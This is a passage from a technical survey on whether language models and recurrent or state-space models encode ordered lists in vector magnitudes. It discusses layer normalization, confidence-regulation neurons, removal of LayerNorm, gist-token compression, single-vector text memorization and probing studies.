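Tripling the whole vector doesn't change what the next layer receives. The lists *aba* and *abb* remain distinguishable because they differ in the ratio of *a* to *b*. In the last row, this ratio shows that the list is still *aba*, and the ratio to the reference shows that the whole list is twice its usual size. Without the reference and the *b* component, layer normalization would erase that information, since it maps both 1 and 3 units of *E*[*a*] alone to 1.73.

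A neuron can compare other amounts with the reference. In the peeling example, finding the first token means distinguishing an amount of at least 1 from an amount of at most 0.67. A neuron that subtracts 0.4 times the reference from the *a* amount is positive only if the *a* amount is above 0.8. Normalization divides the *a* amount and the reference by the same number, so the sign of the result stays the same. Without a reference, the neuron would need a fixed threshold on the normalized amount, which would work only while the divisor stayed within about 20% of its usual value. Any layer that adds the same bias vector at every position can supply a reference.

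Normalization therefore erases absolute codes stored in the vector's overall length, but keeps relative codes. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so it gives the same output for (1.16, 0.40, 2.00) and (2.16, 1.40, 3.00). Losing the average is serious in a vector of three entries, but in a language model it affects only one direction out of thousands.

### Reading normalized amounts and writing raw ones

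Peeling also requires subtraction, which normalization makes harder. A layer reads a normalized copy of the stream but adds its output to the original. If the stored list has a larger magnitude than the layer's weights are set for, the layer can still identify the first token, but it subtracts too little.

Suppose four different tokens have sizes 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and the whole list is 7% too large. After the decoder subtracts the expected sizes of the first three tokens, 0.07 of the first token remains, slightly more than the 0.068 of the fourth. A decoder that picks the largest component would therefore produce the first token again. A list that is too small does not cause this error when all the tokens are different.

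Attention can cause errors of this kind because it copies information from normalized vectors at other positions. The size at which a token enters the list therefore depends on the length its source vector had before normalization. An onion can be peeled several times only if these lengths are predictable.

Vector lengths seem to be fairly predictable in large models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with widths from 2,304 to 8,192. It used only 40 prompts per model. The lengths were tightly clustered, and in the instruction-tuned models their relative spread shrank roughly with the square root of the width. The first token of a text is a well-known exception. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2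 models the first token's vector is typically almost ten times as long as the others.

### How the growth of the stream weakens early content

The stream's overall length also matters because it determines how much a later addition changes its direction. Adding a vector of length 1 can noticeably turn a vector of length 5 but barely turns one of length 50.

The stream tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If *L* layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the sum has length about √*L*. To overwrite what is already there, the next layer has to add a vector about that long. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured the growth across a range of layers in three trained models and found a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

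Layer outputs do not always grow as fast as the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten math problems. In the first half of the network, the length of each layer's output was a fairly steady fraction of the stream's length. The fraction dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training penalizes large weights.

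An early component that no later layer changes therefore shrinks relative to the whole stream. If the stream grows by a factor of 4.4, the component keeps 23% of its original relative size. All items of an onion shrink together, so the ratios between them stay the same, but the interference from newer content does not shrink with them.

Suppose a stream of width 4,096 holds an onion whose first token has size 1, along with other content of total length 5 in random directions. A readout for one token then picks up interference of about 5/64, or 0.08, which already exceeds the fourth token's size of 0.064. If the other content grows to a length of 22, the interference rises to 0.34, and even the second token, at 0.4, is barely readable. A list stored in linear slots, with every token at size 1, would remain mostly readable. A trained network can keep new content away from the list's directions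 or rewrite the list at a larger size, but an onion needs this more than slots do. The growth of the stream therefore favors onions that are read within a few layers of being written.

The learned normalization weights γ also change in size with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that they grow almost steadily through the layers of LLaMA-2 7B and interprets them as a code for depth. These weights are the same for every text, so their growth is not evidence that the model stores information about its input as magnitudes.

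The residual stream's norm does not need to grow. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes an architecture that adds each update at right angles to the stream, which made the norm about 120 times smaller than in the baseline.

### Changing length and direction separately in Pythia models

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much a pretrained model depends on the length of its activation vectors. They either multiplied a vector by a constant, which changes only its length, or rotated it toward a random perpendicular direction without changing its length. Both changes moved the vector the same distance, so that the comparison was fair.

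They made these changes at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Vectors in these layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25, so a distance of 5 is a fifth to a third of their length. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also measured accuracy on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Without any change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

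| Distance moved | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Accuracy, length changed | Accuracy, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, changing the direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing the length. But at a distance of 5, changing the length lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 points, compared with 1.6 for changing the direction. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly different functions.

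Small changes in length did little damage because, after normalization, the next layer receives the same input as before. The damage arises later, when layers add outputs of the usual size to a stream that is now too long or too short. Lengthening a vector from 20 to 25 makes the next addition count for 20% less, and shortening it to 15 makes the addition count for a third more. With changes at eight layers in a row, these shifts can build up. The agreement result may therefore mean only that grammar depends on the balance between older and newer content, not that the length itself holds grammatical information.

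Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length records how deep a word sits in its sentence's grammatical tree. They found a correlation of 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Changing the lengths reduced the correlation to 0.036, but random changes in length would weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model uses it. The length also gave probes little information about part of speech. They were right 81.6% of the time from the direction alone and 29.7% from the length alone, with chance at 16.7%.

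Rotations nearly doubled the loss at a distance of 5 but hardly affected agreement, which is also odd. The agreement test compares two almost identical sentences, so perhaps much of the disruption affects both and cancels out.

In a follow-up experiment, they reinserted the original outputs of some components into the disrupted model. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs undid 29.9% of the increase in loss from length changes and 13.7% of the increase from rotations. Restoring the attention outputs undid 15.2% of the increase from length changes and 28.4% of the increase from rotations.

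The pattern also does not generalize to other models. In OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, rotations again did far more damage to the loss, but restoring attention helped more after length changes than after rotations. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the loss result reversed, with small changes in length doing about five times as much damage as rotations. RMSNorm and LayerNorm have the same invariance to rescaling, so it cannot explain this reversal. TinyLlama is the only RMSNorm model in the study and differs from Pythia in other ways.

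The study is small, with five random seeds and no model above 1.4 billion parameters. It also cannot detect an onion representation, because scaling the whole vector leaves every ratio within it unchanged at the point of the edit.

### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Some pretrained models use the size of one component relative to the rest, and this works because of normalization. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights, yet they write almost entirely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next words. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have so little effect.

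Writing in these directions still makes the vector longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number. This brings the word scores closer together, and the model becomes less confident without much change in its ranking of the words. Suppose the reference in the three-component example is such an ignored direction and the model's scores for the words *a* and *b* are five times their normalized amounts. When the reference is 2, the probability of *a* is 94% and that of *b* is 6%. Raising the reference to 4 lowers the probability of *a* to 83%.

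To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization respond and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect on the loss much smaller for six suspected confidence neurons. They found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. One neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes active when a text repeats itself, which makes the next word easy to predict. Holding it at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%.

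*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found confidence neurons in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable way to identify them. The models were given a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked to complete the same sentence again. Averaging out the confidence neurons made the models slightly more likely to copy the false statement. In Phi-1.5, among prompts on which the model had originally given neither the true nor the false answer, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among prompts on which it had relied on its own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%.

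*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder latents in directions that don't directly affect the word scores. Some of these latents changed the entropy much more than random latents did, apparently through RMSNorm.

Confidence neurons show that training can exploit normalization. Unlike onion representations, they do not save space, because each neuron writes in its own directions and its strength represents only one quantity.

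### Removing normalization from trained models

If a model relied heavily on normalization, removing it should do a lot of damage. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that GPT-2 Small can do without it after brief further training. Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor σ with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, training further after each replacement. Kanavalau and colleagues phased out all the divisors together. The table gives the loss on web text similar to GPT-2's training data.

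| GPT-2 size | All LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the final one removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The increases are small, at most 0.07. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of only 0.0087 after replacing all 25 normalizations in a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function. But the models can fail badly on unusual text. Baroni and colleagues' XL model had an average loss of 130 on a more varied collection because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues' corresponding model had a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.47 with LayerNorm. None of these experiments tested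 a model as large as current ones.

These results fit the finding that vector lengths vary little at a given layer. Dividing by the usual length is then almost the same as dividing by the actual one. The first token's vector was much longer, so its length had to change. It reached about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers of the model without LayerNorm.

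We can learn little about onions by removing LayerNorm, because the fixed divisor that replaces it preserves the ratios between components just as a variable one does, so a model that used an onion could keep it. Removing LayerNorm does disable the confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm, and replacing their activations with their averages had no effect on the loss in the version without it. That version was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

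Without the final normalization, the length of the final vector affects the output again. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that once the correct word has the highest score, lengthening this vector lowers the loss by making the prediction more confident. The vector's absolute length therefore encodes confidence. In their experiments, the scores grew rapidly until an added penalty held the length near a fixed target.

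Other designs replace normalization with a function that acts on each entry of the vector separately. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that one such function, Derf, consistently outperformed LayerNorm on language, images, speech and DNA. Derf does not cancel a change in the vector's length, so doubling the vector changes the next layer's input. If large language models used such functions, the main argument against absolute codes would no longer apply to them.

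## When a transformer must pack a list into one vector

Layer normalization does not stop a transformer from using an onion representation, but a transformer usually does not need one. Its attention can read the separate vector it keeps for each token, whereas a recurrent network has only one vector for the whole list. To repeat a list, a transformer can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and copy the token that followed, so no single vector has to hold more than a token and its neighbor.

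Next-token training puts little pressure on a transformer to store more than this. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) found that the vectors inside language models typically contain little information about the input, regardless of how much data and computation went into training. Autoencoders, which learn to regenerate their whole input, stored it almost perfectly. Badger attributes the difference to the next-token objective not being invertible. Many different texts have the same likely next word, so a model can score well without keeping what distinguishes them. Models trained on next-token prediction and input regeneration together learned to form and read information-rich vectors.

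The capacity argument for magnitude codes therefore applies mainly where the network cannot access the original tokens. An experimenter can block a transformer's attention to them, and some methods for compressing long texts do the same to save computation. State-space models are recurrent, so they have only a fixed-size memory of earlier tokens.

### An ordered pair in one vector

*Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, studies the smallest version of the problem. A transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward neurons has to copy an ordered pair of tokens, and the task is constrained so that both tokens must pass through one vector.

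An attention head gives each token it reads a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and writes the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. For a pair, one head writes

$$v = \alpha_1 E[t_1] + \alpha_2 E[t_2],\qquad \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2} = e^{s_1 - s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores. With equal weights, *ab* and *ba* produce the same vector and the order disappears. With weights of 0.71 and 0.29, *ab* becomes 0.71 *E*[*a*] + 0.29 *E*[*b*], and *ba* has the two amounts reversed. Unequal attention is thus enough to write a relative magnitude code.

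Earlier theoretical work had predicted a code based on direction, such as matrix binding. In matrix binding, the network multiplies the first token's vector by one matrix and the second token's by another, and stores $M_1E[t_1] + M_2E[t_2]$. A linear readout can recover both tokens if the stored vector has enough dimensions. *Order by Scale* presents evidence that its model used the weighted sum instead, and calls this the first controlled demonstration of a relative code in attention-only transformers.

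The structure of a single head favors encoding order in the sizes of vectors rather than their directions. The head applies the same matrix to everything it copies, so it cannot turn the first token's vector one way and the second token's another. Adding a position vector to each token doesn't help, because with equal weights the sum is *E*[*a*] + *E*[*b*] plus the same two position vectors in both orders. Two heads could do matrix binding, with one reading the first token and the other reading the second. If this is why the magnitude code appears, it should be less common in models with more heads.

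The weights in the trained model are less regular than 0.71 and 0.29. The graded latent in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tracks the difference between the two weights, so that difference must vary from pair to pair. When the researchers rescaled the latent, the model's outputs swapped, which is the best published evidence that the model uses the sizes of the weights.

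### Reading the pair back

A linear readout fails on this code, as it does on a longer onion. A probe meant to detect *b* in second place wrongly scores *bc* above *cb* if it responds more strongly to *E*[*b*] than to *E*[*c*].

The transformer can still recover the pair one token at a time as it writes. It outputs the token with the larger amount first, and an attention head then subtracts some multiple of that token's vector from the packed one. For *ab*, subtracting 0.6 of *E*[*a*] leaves 0.11 of *E*[*a*] and 0.29 of *E*[*b*], so the next output is *b*. For *aa*, the same subtraction leaves only 0.40 of *E*[*a*], so the next output is *a* again. This requires no neurons, at least when the token vectors are perpendicular.

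The same head could pack a longer list. If the score falls by 0.92 from each position to the next, each weight is 0.4 times the one before it, as in the onion formula. The table gives these weights and the range of amounts the model could subtract and still produce the right second token for every possible list.

| List length | Weight of first token | Weight of second token | Weight of third token | Amounts that work |
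|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

The individual weights depend on the length of the list because they must add up to 1, but their ratios do not. An onion that one attention head writes is therefore naturally a relative code. Subtracting 0.6 works at all three lengths, though the margin shrinks as the list grows. A transformer has a simple way to write an onion and read it in order, but *Order by Scale* does not address whether training finds it for lists longer than two. The future work it proposes is to remove the constraints on its toy setting and then look for the code in large language models.

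### Three tokens in one vector without a magnitude code

The two-layer transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* also packs several tokens into the vector at one position, but it uses a linear code rather than a magnitude code. *Investigating Relational Composition*, an unsigned write-up that appears to describe the same project, gives the details. Each prompt contained five to eight facts, each with an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. A query then named a relation and an entity, and the model had to return the matching second entity. The model had two attention heads per layer and a width of 256, and it reached 100% accuracy after 16 million training examples.

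The model stored each fact at its comma. One head in the first layer copied the first entity and the relation, and the other copied the second entity, a split that a single head cannot achieve. A linear probe recovered the second entity 100% of the time from the output of the head that copied it and 0% of the time from the other head's output.

The first head packs two items into its output by addition. For each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, the write-up compared the average vector with the sum of three vectors, one shared, one for the entity and one for the relation. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9996, and the lowest was 0.992.

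The head does not need to record order here, because an entity cannot be mistaken for a relation. Leaving order out also helps, because the query names the relation before the entity, the reverse of the order in the facts, and a sum without order is the same both ways. The second layer could therefore find the right fact by comparing the query's vector with the vector at each comma. It selected the right comma in every test prompt.

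Copying the address of the right fact to the comma of a wrong one left the model split between the two answers. It switched fully to the wrong fact only when the researchers also corrupted the original address. With both changes, the difference between the two answers' scores went from 24.5 in favor of the right fact to 24.5 in favor of the wrong one.

This network also had spare capacity. If it drew on 100 entities and ten relations, each comma holds three items out of about 210, a load of about 0.06, compared with 0.79 for the narrow GRUs. So the result shows that a transformer with two heads and spare dimensions stores a small group of tokens linearly, but it gives little evidence about storage at high load.

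### Gist tokens and average pooling

Language models face this bottleneck in practice when someone wants to shorten what they have to attend to. In 2023, Mu and colleagues proposed gist tokens, which are extra tokens placed between a text and a question about it. During training, a mask stops the question and the answer from attending to the text, so the gist tokens have to carry whatever information the answer needs. After training, the model can discard the text and keep only the gist tokens.

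A gist token passes on information from every layer, so it holds more than one vector, but it is still a narrow channel. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) measured how much information gets through. They trained Gemma 2 2B on six datasets whose texts averaged between 20 and 3,475 tokens. Tenfold compression barely hurt performance on short instructions of about 20 tokens, but errors rose sharply on the longer texts.

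The model also struggled with longer texts when nothing was compressed. With as many gist tokens as text tokens, it only has to copy, so limited capacity can't explain why it did noticeably worse than with the full text on every dataset except the short instructions. On two of them, it did little better than a model that wasn't given the text. One possible cause was that the copied information reaches the question one layer later than it normally would, but correcting this delay helped only slightly. Petrov and colleagues' GistPool, which did work, corrects the delay and also gives the compression step its own weights, spreads the gist tokens evenly through the text and limits each one to a stretch of it.

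Average pooling is a much simpler method and more informative about codes. It replaces every two, five or ten neighboring activation vectors with their average. The model trains on these averages, but the compression step has no trainable parameters. On three of the question-answering datasets, average pooling made roughly half as many errors as gist tokens. At low compression, it performed almost as well as the full text on all but the longest dataset.

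An average gives every token the same weight, so it doesn't grade tokens by position. This presumably works because a transformer's vectors already reflect each token's position and context, which keeps neighboring tokens distinguishable in the average. Questions about a story also rarely depend on the exact order of adjacent words. A model can therefore pack several positions into one vector without a magnitude code when the task depends more on content than on order.

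*Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inserts memory tokens at intervals and trains the model to store in each one the text just before it. As in GistPool, each vector has less to store because it covers only its own part of the text.

### How much text fits in one vector

Reproducing a text word for word requires the vector to hold much more information than answering questions about the text does. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a simple method that adds one new token to a language model's vocabulary, freezes everything else, and trains only that token's vector until the model writes out a chosen text after seeing the token. Each new text needs its own token and another round of training.

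*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how many tokens a vector of this kind can hold, and the most it found was 1,568. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B, a small openly available model, reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

Vectors that the model can write quickly hold far less. *GradMem* (2026) trains a model so that one or two update steps are enough to write a text into memory vectors, which an unchanged copy of the model then reads. With Llama-3.2-3B, one vector held 32 tokens at 99% accuracy, and two vectors held 64 tokens at 95%. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) adds its vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer rather than to the input. It optimizes the vector for 40 steps while the model is given the correct previous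 tokens, then has the model generate the text on its own. If the model fails, the method optimizes the vector for 20 more steps, this time giving the model its own output.

The table compares these vectors with the ones in the GRU experiment. The load assumes one linear feature for every combination of token and position, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 for the Llama models. The last column estimates how much information the vector must supply. For ordinary text, this is 3.6 bits per token, which corresponds to the loss of GPT-2 XL, because the model can predict the rest of the information in each token.

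| Stored vector | Width | Tokens | Load | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, random lists | 64 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| *GradMem*, Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 448 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The vectors in *GradMem* have room for ordinary linear storage, but fully optimized vectors do not if they store every token separately. In that case, their load is five times that of the narrow GRUs. It would fall to the GRUs' level only if the model could predict four of every five tokens without the vector, which is optimistic for a small model. Measured in bits, though, the two loads are about equal.

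These vectors also meet the other precondition for an onion, because the model recites the text from the beginning and receives each token back as input. They match the conditions of the GRU experiment more closely than any other known part of a large language model's computation.

### What code an optimized vector might use

No published study seems to have worked out how these vectors encode their text, but precision limits rule out the simplest candidate, a single onion. In an onion with *g* = 0.4, the scale falls below the precision of a 32-bit number after about 19 tokens. A single onion of 448 tokens would need *g* to be about 0.96 to stay above that limit, and peeling is unreliable once *g* exceeds 0.5. The vector could still hold two dozen short onions, each in its own 85 or so dimensions. This would combine slots and magnitudes, as uneven decay rates may do in a GRU.

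The code could also work by association. Each stored item would link a few words to the word that follows them, without marking where the list begins or ends. The model would use the words it had just written to look up the next one. The token-pair subspaces in the GRU experiment were a small version of this.

Two experiments that need fairly little compute could tell these apart. The first is to give the model the vector and ten words from halfway through the text. A model that looks up associations should be able to continue from there, but a model that peels should fail because it has not yet subtracted the earlier words. The second is to add a little noise to the vector and measure the accuracy at each position, feeding in the correct previous tokens so that one mistake does not cause others. An onion would lose its late tokens first, whereas slots or associations would lose tokens throughout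 the text, most often the least predictable words.

A positive result would show that a language model can read magnitude codes, but not that it writes them. An optimizer outside the model produces these vectors and can exploit anything the frozen model responds to. The models in *GradMem* come a little closer to writing their own vectors, since their training shapes how they write, but those vectors have enough capacity that they don't need such a code.

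### State-space models

State-space models have to carry a packed memory all the time. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token. In the simplest form the update is

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + B x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, *B* is a fixed matrix and λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. After *L* tokens the state is

$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \lambda^{L-j} B x_j .$$

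This is an onion representation in which the newest token has the largest magnitude, so the tokens are naturally read back from last to first. A GRU that has to repeat a list from the start must learn to close its gates to grade the tokens by magnitude, but this layer produces a graded sum without learning anything.

Real state-space layers use many decay rates, which can make the sum linearly readable again. Suppose one channel decays at 0.9 and another at 0.5, and both receive the amounts $u_1$ and then $u_2$. They then hold $0.9u_1 + u_2$ and $0.5u_1 + u_2$. The difference is $0.4u_1$, so without noise a weighted sum recovers the first amount exactly. With independent errors of 0.01 in each channel, the error in $u_1$ is about 0.035, and with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 it would be about 0.14. A longer list needs more channels, and their rates must be closer together. Whether such a state counts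 as an onion or as linear storage therefore depends on how many rates the layer has and how precisely it stores its numbers.

A fixed state also limits how much any such model can copy. A state of *b* bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ lists, and a random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a long enough random list will not fit. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while state-space models are limited by their fixed state. It also reports that pretrained transformers were much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from their context.

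Poor copying alone doesn't show that a model uses a magnitude code. Each layer has its own state, usually with several numbers per channel, so there may be enough room for a short list. Newer state-space designs also compute their decay rates from the current token. This gives them something like the GRU's gate, which they can use to build either slots or an onion.

Hybrid models, which mix state-space layers with attention layers, have even less need to pack lists. Their attention layers can copy exact wording from the stored tokens, so their state-space layers can specialize in information that does not depend on exact wording. A hybrid whose attention covers only recent text would be the exception, because older lists would be stored only in the state.

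There appears to be no published test of whether trained state-space language models learn onion representations. The tools from the GRU experiment should transfer fairly directly, since there is again a single state to edit after the last token of a list. A language model that can recite a short random list would be enough to start with. The main complication is that the list may be spread over the states of many layers, so editing one layer's state could fail even if every layer used an onion representation.

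## What searches in pretrained language models have found

Researchers can get a small transformer to learn a magnitude code, but few studies have looked for one in a model trained on ordinary text. Those studies, and others with other aims, show that some language models use the size of a vector to track a quantity. They also show features that lie on circles and curves instead of along single directions. In almost all of these cases, a component holds one item at a time, whereas an onion holds several items in the same directions.

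### Size as a measure of position

The most direct test concerns attention heads in GPT-2 Small that seemed very likely to use a magnitude code. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* identifies five heads near the start of the network that write the current position into the residual stream. Three of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the current position. The vector they copy from that token is always the same, but the amount of attention they give it depends on the current position. In one head, the model's position vectors explain 99.6% of the variation in that amount. A head that copies a fixed vector in varying amounts would seem bound to encode position in the length of the vector it writes.

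The paper checked this by comparing position with the length of the position-dependent part of each head's output, and found the weak correlation mentioned earlier (at most 0.31). Position correlated much more strongly with the signed amount along the main axis (at least 0.93). That amount went from positive through zero to negative over the text, so the length was greatest at the ends and smallest in the middle. A component along another axis traced an arc. The paper concludes that these heads store position as a coordinate along fixed axes, not as a magnitude.

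This conclusion depends on the baseline. The paper measures each output relative to the head's average output for the same token. Suppose a head writes 1, 2 and 3 units of a fixed vector at the beginning, middle and end of a text. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves −1, 0 and 1, whose lengths of 1, 0 and 1 no longer increase with position. Attention weights are never negative, so the amount these heads copy from the first token cannot change sign either. The low correlation therefore doesn't rule out a raw output whose size tracks position. Later layers can read the amount along a fixed axis with a weighted sum in both cases.

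The model uses this signal. Removing the 20 dimensions in which the heads write position raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0011 for 20 random dimensions. The increase was largest, at 0.028, when the model was predicting tokens inside a number. Gemma-2-2B has no comparable group of heads. It handles position within the attention computation, and the vectors that its heads copy do not contain absolute position.

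*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), which studies how a model writes sentences of a requested length, found a case where the raw length of a vector does track a quantity. For every attention head in layer 18, the researchers measured the length of the vector it copied from the word that names the unit of sentence length. Only three heads copied a noticeable amount. Their combined output grew smoothly as the sentence approached its target length and peaked just before it, for both short and long targets. The vector a head copies from an earlier token changes only in size as the text continues, so the growth must come from rising attention to that word.

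This method can detect an absolute code for one quantity, and it appears to have found one. The lengths alone don't show how later layers use the signal. A single count stored by scaling a fixed vector is also a linear feature, so this result is compatible with linear storage.

### The length of the whole vector

A transformer could also store information in the length of the residual stream vector at a token. Vardhan and Teja suggested that this length records how deep a word sits in its sentence's grammatical tree, based on a weak correlation in Pythia. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares structural probes trained on raw residual stream vectors with probes trained on the same vectors after layer normalization. A structural probe looks for a linear map that makes the distances between word vectors match the distances between words in the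 tree. A linear map can reproduce everything that normalization does except the division by the vector's own size, so the comparison isolates the effect of size.

At their best layers, the probes recovered 77.55% of the grammatical links from the raw vectors and 77.41% from the normalized ones. The average difference across layers was half a percentage point, and it exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where the vectors' length grows sharply. If length held much grammatical information in a form that these probes could use, normalization should have lowered their scores more. The comparison does not test for onions, because normalization keeps the ratios between components.

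Confidence neurons remain the best-established example of pretrained models using a vector's size. They lengthen the final vector, which makes normalization shrink the word scores. Stolfo and colleagues point out that conventional analyses could easily miss this mechanism because they usually measure only a neuron's direct effect on the scores and ignore normalization.

### Different meanings at different strengths

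*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) looks for something closer to a magnitude code in individual neurons of Llama and GPT-2 models. It claims that one neuron can represent several concepts, each in its own range of activation. The researchers grouped a neuron's activations on news articles by topic. Each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the distributions overlapped little in the neurons most relevant to a topic. In one neuron, texts with activations near the average for science and technology used core technical vocabulary, while texts near the upper boundary mixed technology with business terms such as "subscription plans".

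Sorting examples by strength in this way can reveal a magnitude code, which would matter if the ranges had separate meanings for the model. Reading a neuron that meant "technology" at medium strength and "business" at high strength would require more than one threshold. But a neuron that responds to commercial vocabulary would produce a similar pattern, because articles about technology contain some of it and articles about business contain more. Its strength would then measure only the amount of commercial vocabulary. The distributions and sample texts can't distinguish these explanations, so a test has to change the activation from one range to another and check whether the model behaves as if the concept had changed or only become stronger or weaker.

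### The tests that identified the onion

Csordás and colleagues identified the onion representation in their GRUs with a peeling probe and with edits that changed one token at its own scale. No one appears to have published either test on a pretrained language model, or an experiment that rescales one item in a stored list to see whether its position changes.

The nearest existing tool is an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the procedure:

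1. Compare the activation vector with every direction in the dictionary and choose the best match.
2. Measure how much of that direction the vector contains and subtract it.
3. Repeat with the remainder.

The remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, and it gets shorter with each step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) developed this design for features that form hierarchies and argues that working on the remainder also reveals features that the network embeds nonlinearly.

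Matching pursuit differs from a peeling probe in how much it subtracts. The list *aba* in the earlier example is stored as 1.16*E*[*a*] + 0.40*E*[*b*]. A peeling probe subtracts exactly 1 of *E*[*a*] and later finds the remaining 0.16, which comes from the last token. Matching pursuit subtracts all 1.16 at once, so it returns one *a* and one *b* and misses the second *a*. When all the tokens in a list are different and their vectors are perpendicular, matching pursuit selects them in list order.

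This suggests running such an autoencoder on vectors from which a language model recites a list, and comparing the autoencoder's order of selection with the order of the list. Vompa has trained an autoencoder of this kind on Qwen3-4B, but measured only how well its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. Agreement between the two orders would show where to try the edits, but it would not be proof, since a model might write earlier or more important items at a larger size.

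### How language models keep track of order

Several studies have examined how pretrained models store the order of items in a text, without looking specifically for magnitude codes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) used prompts that list several boxes and their contents and then ask what one box contains. It found that the main direction of variation among the vectors for the boxes or their contents followed the order in which the text introduced them. Moving a vector along this direction changed the answer. A model that had correctly answered that Box Z contained the coffee instead answered "the stone" or "the map", which were in other boxes.

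If *u* is the direction for order, the two ways of storing the *n*th item look like this:

$$\text{order direction: } E[t_n] + n\,u, \qquad \text{onion: } g^{\,n-1}E[t_n].$$

In the simplified expression on the left, each item's vector keeps its full size and a separate vector marks the item's place, so a later layer can read the place without identifying the item. In the onion, the size of the item's own vector gives its place. The intervention supports the expression on the left because the researchers could change an item's place by moving along one shared direction.

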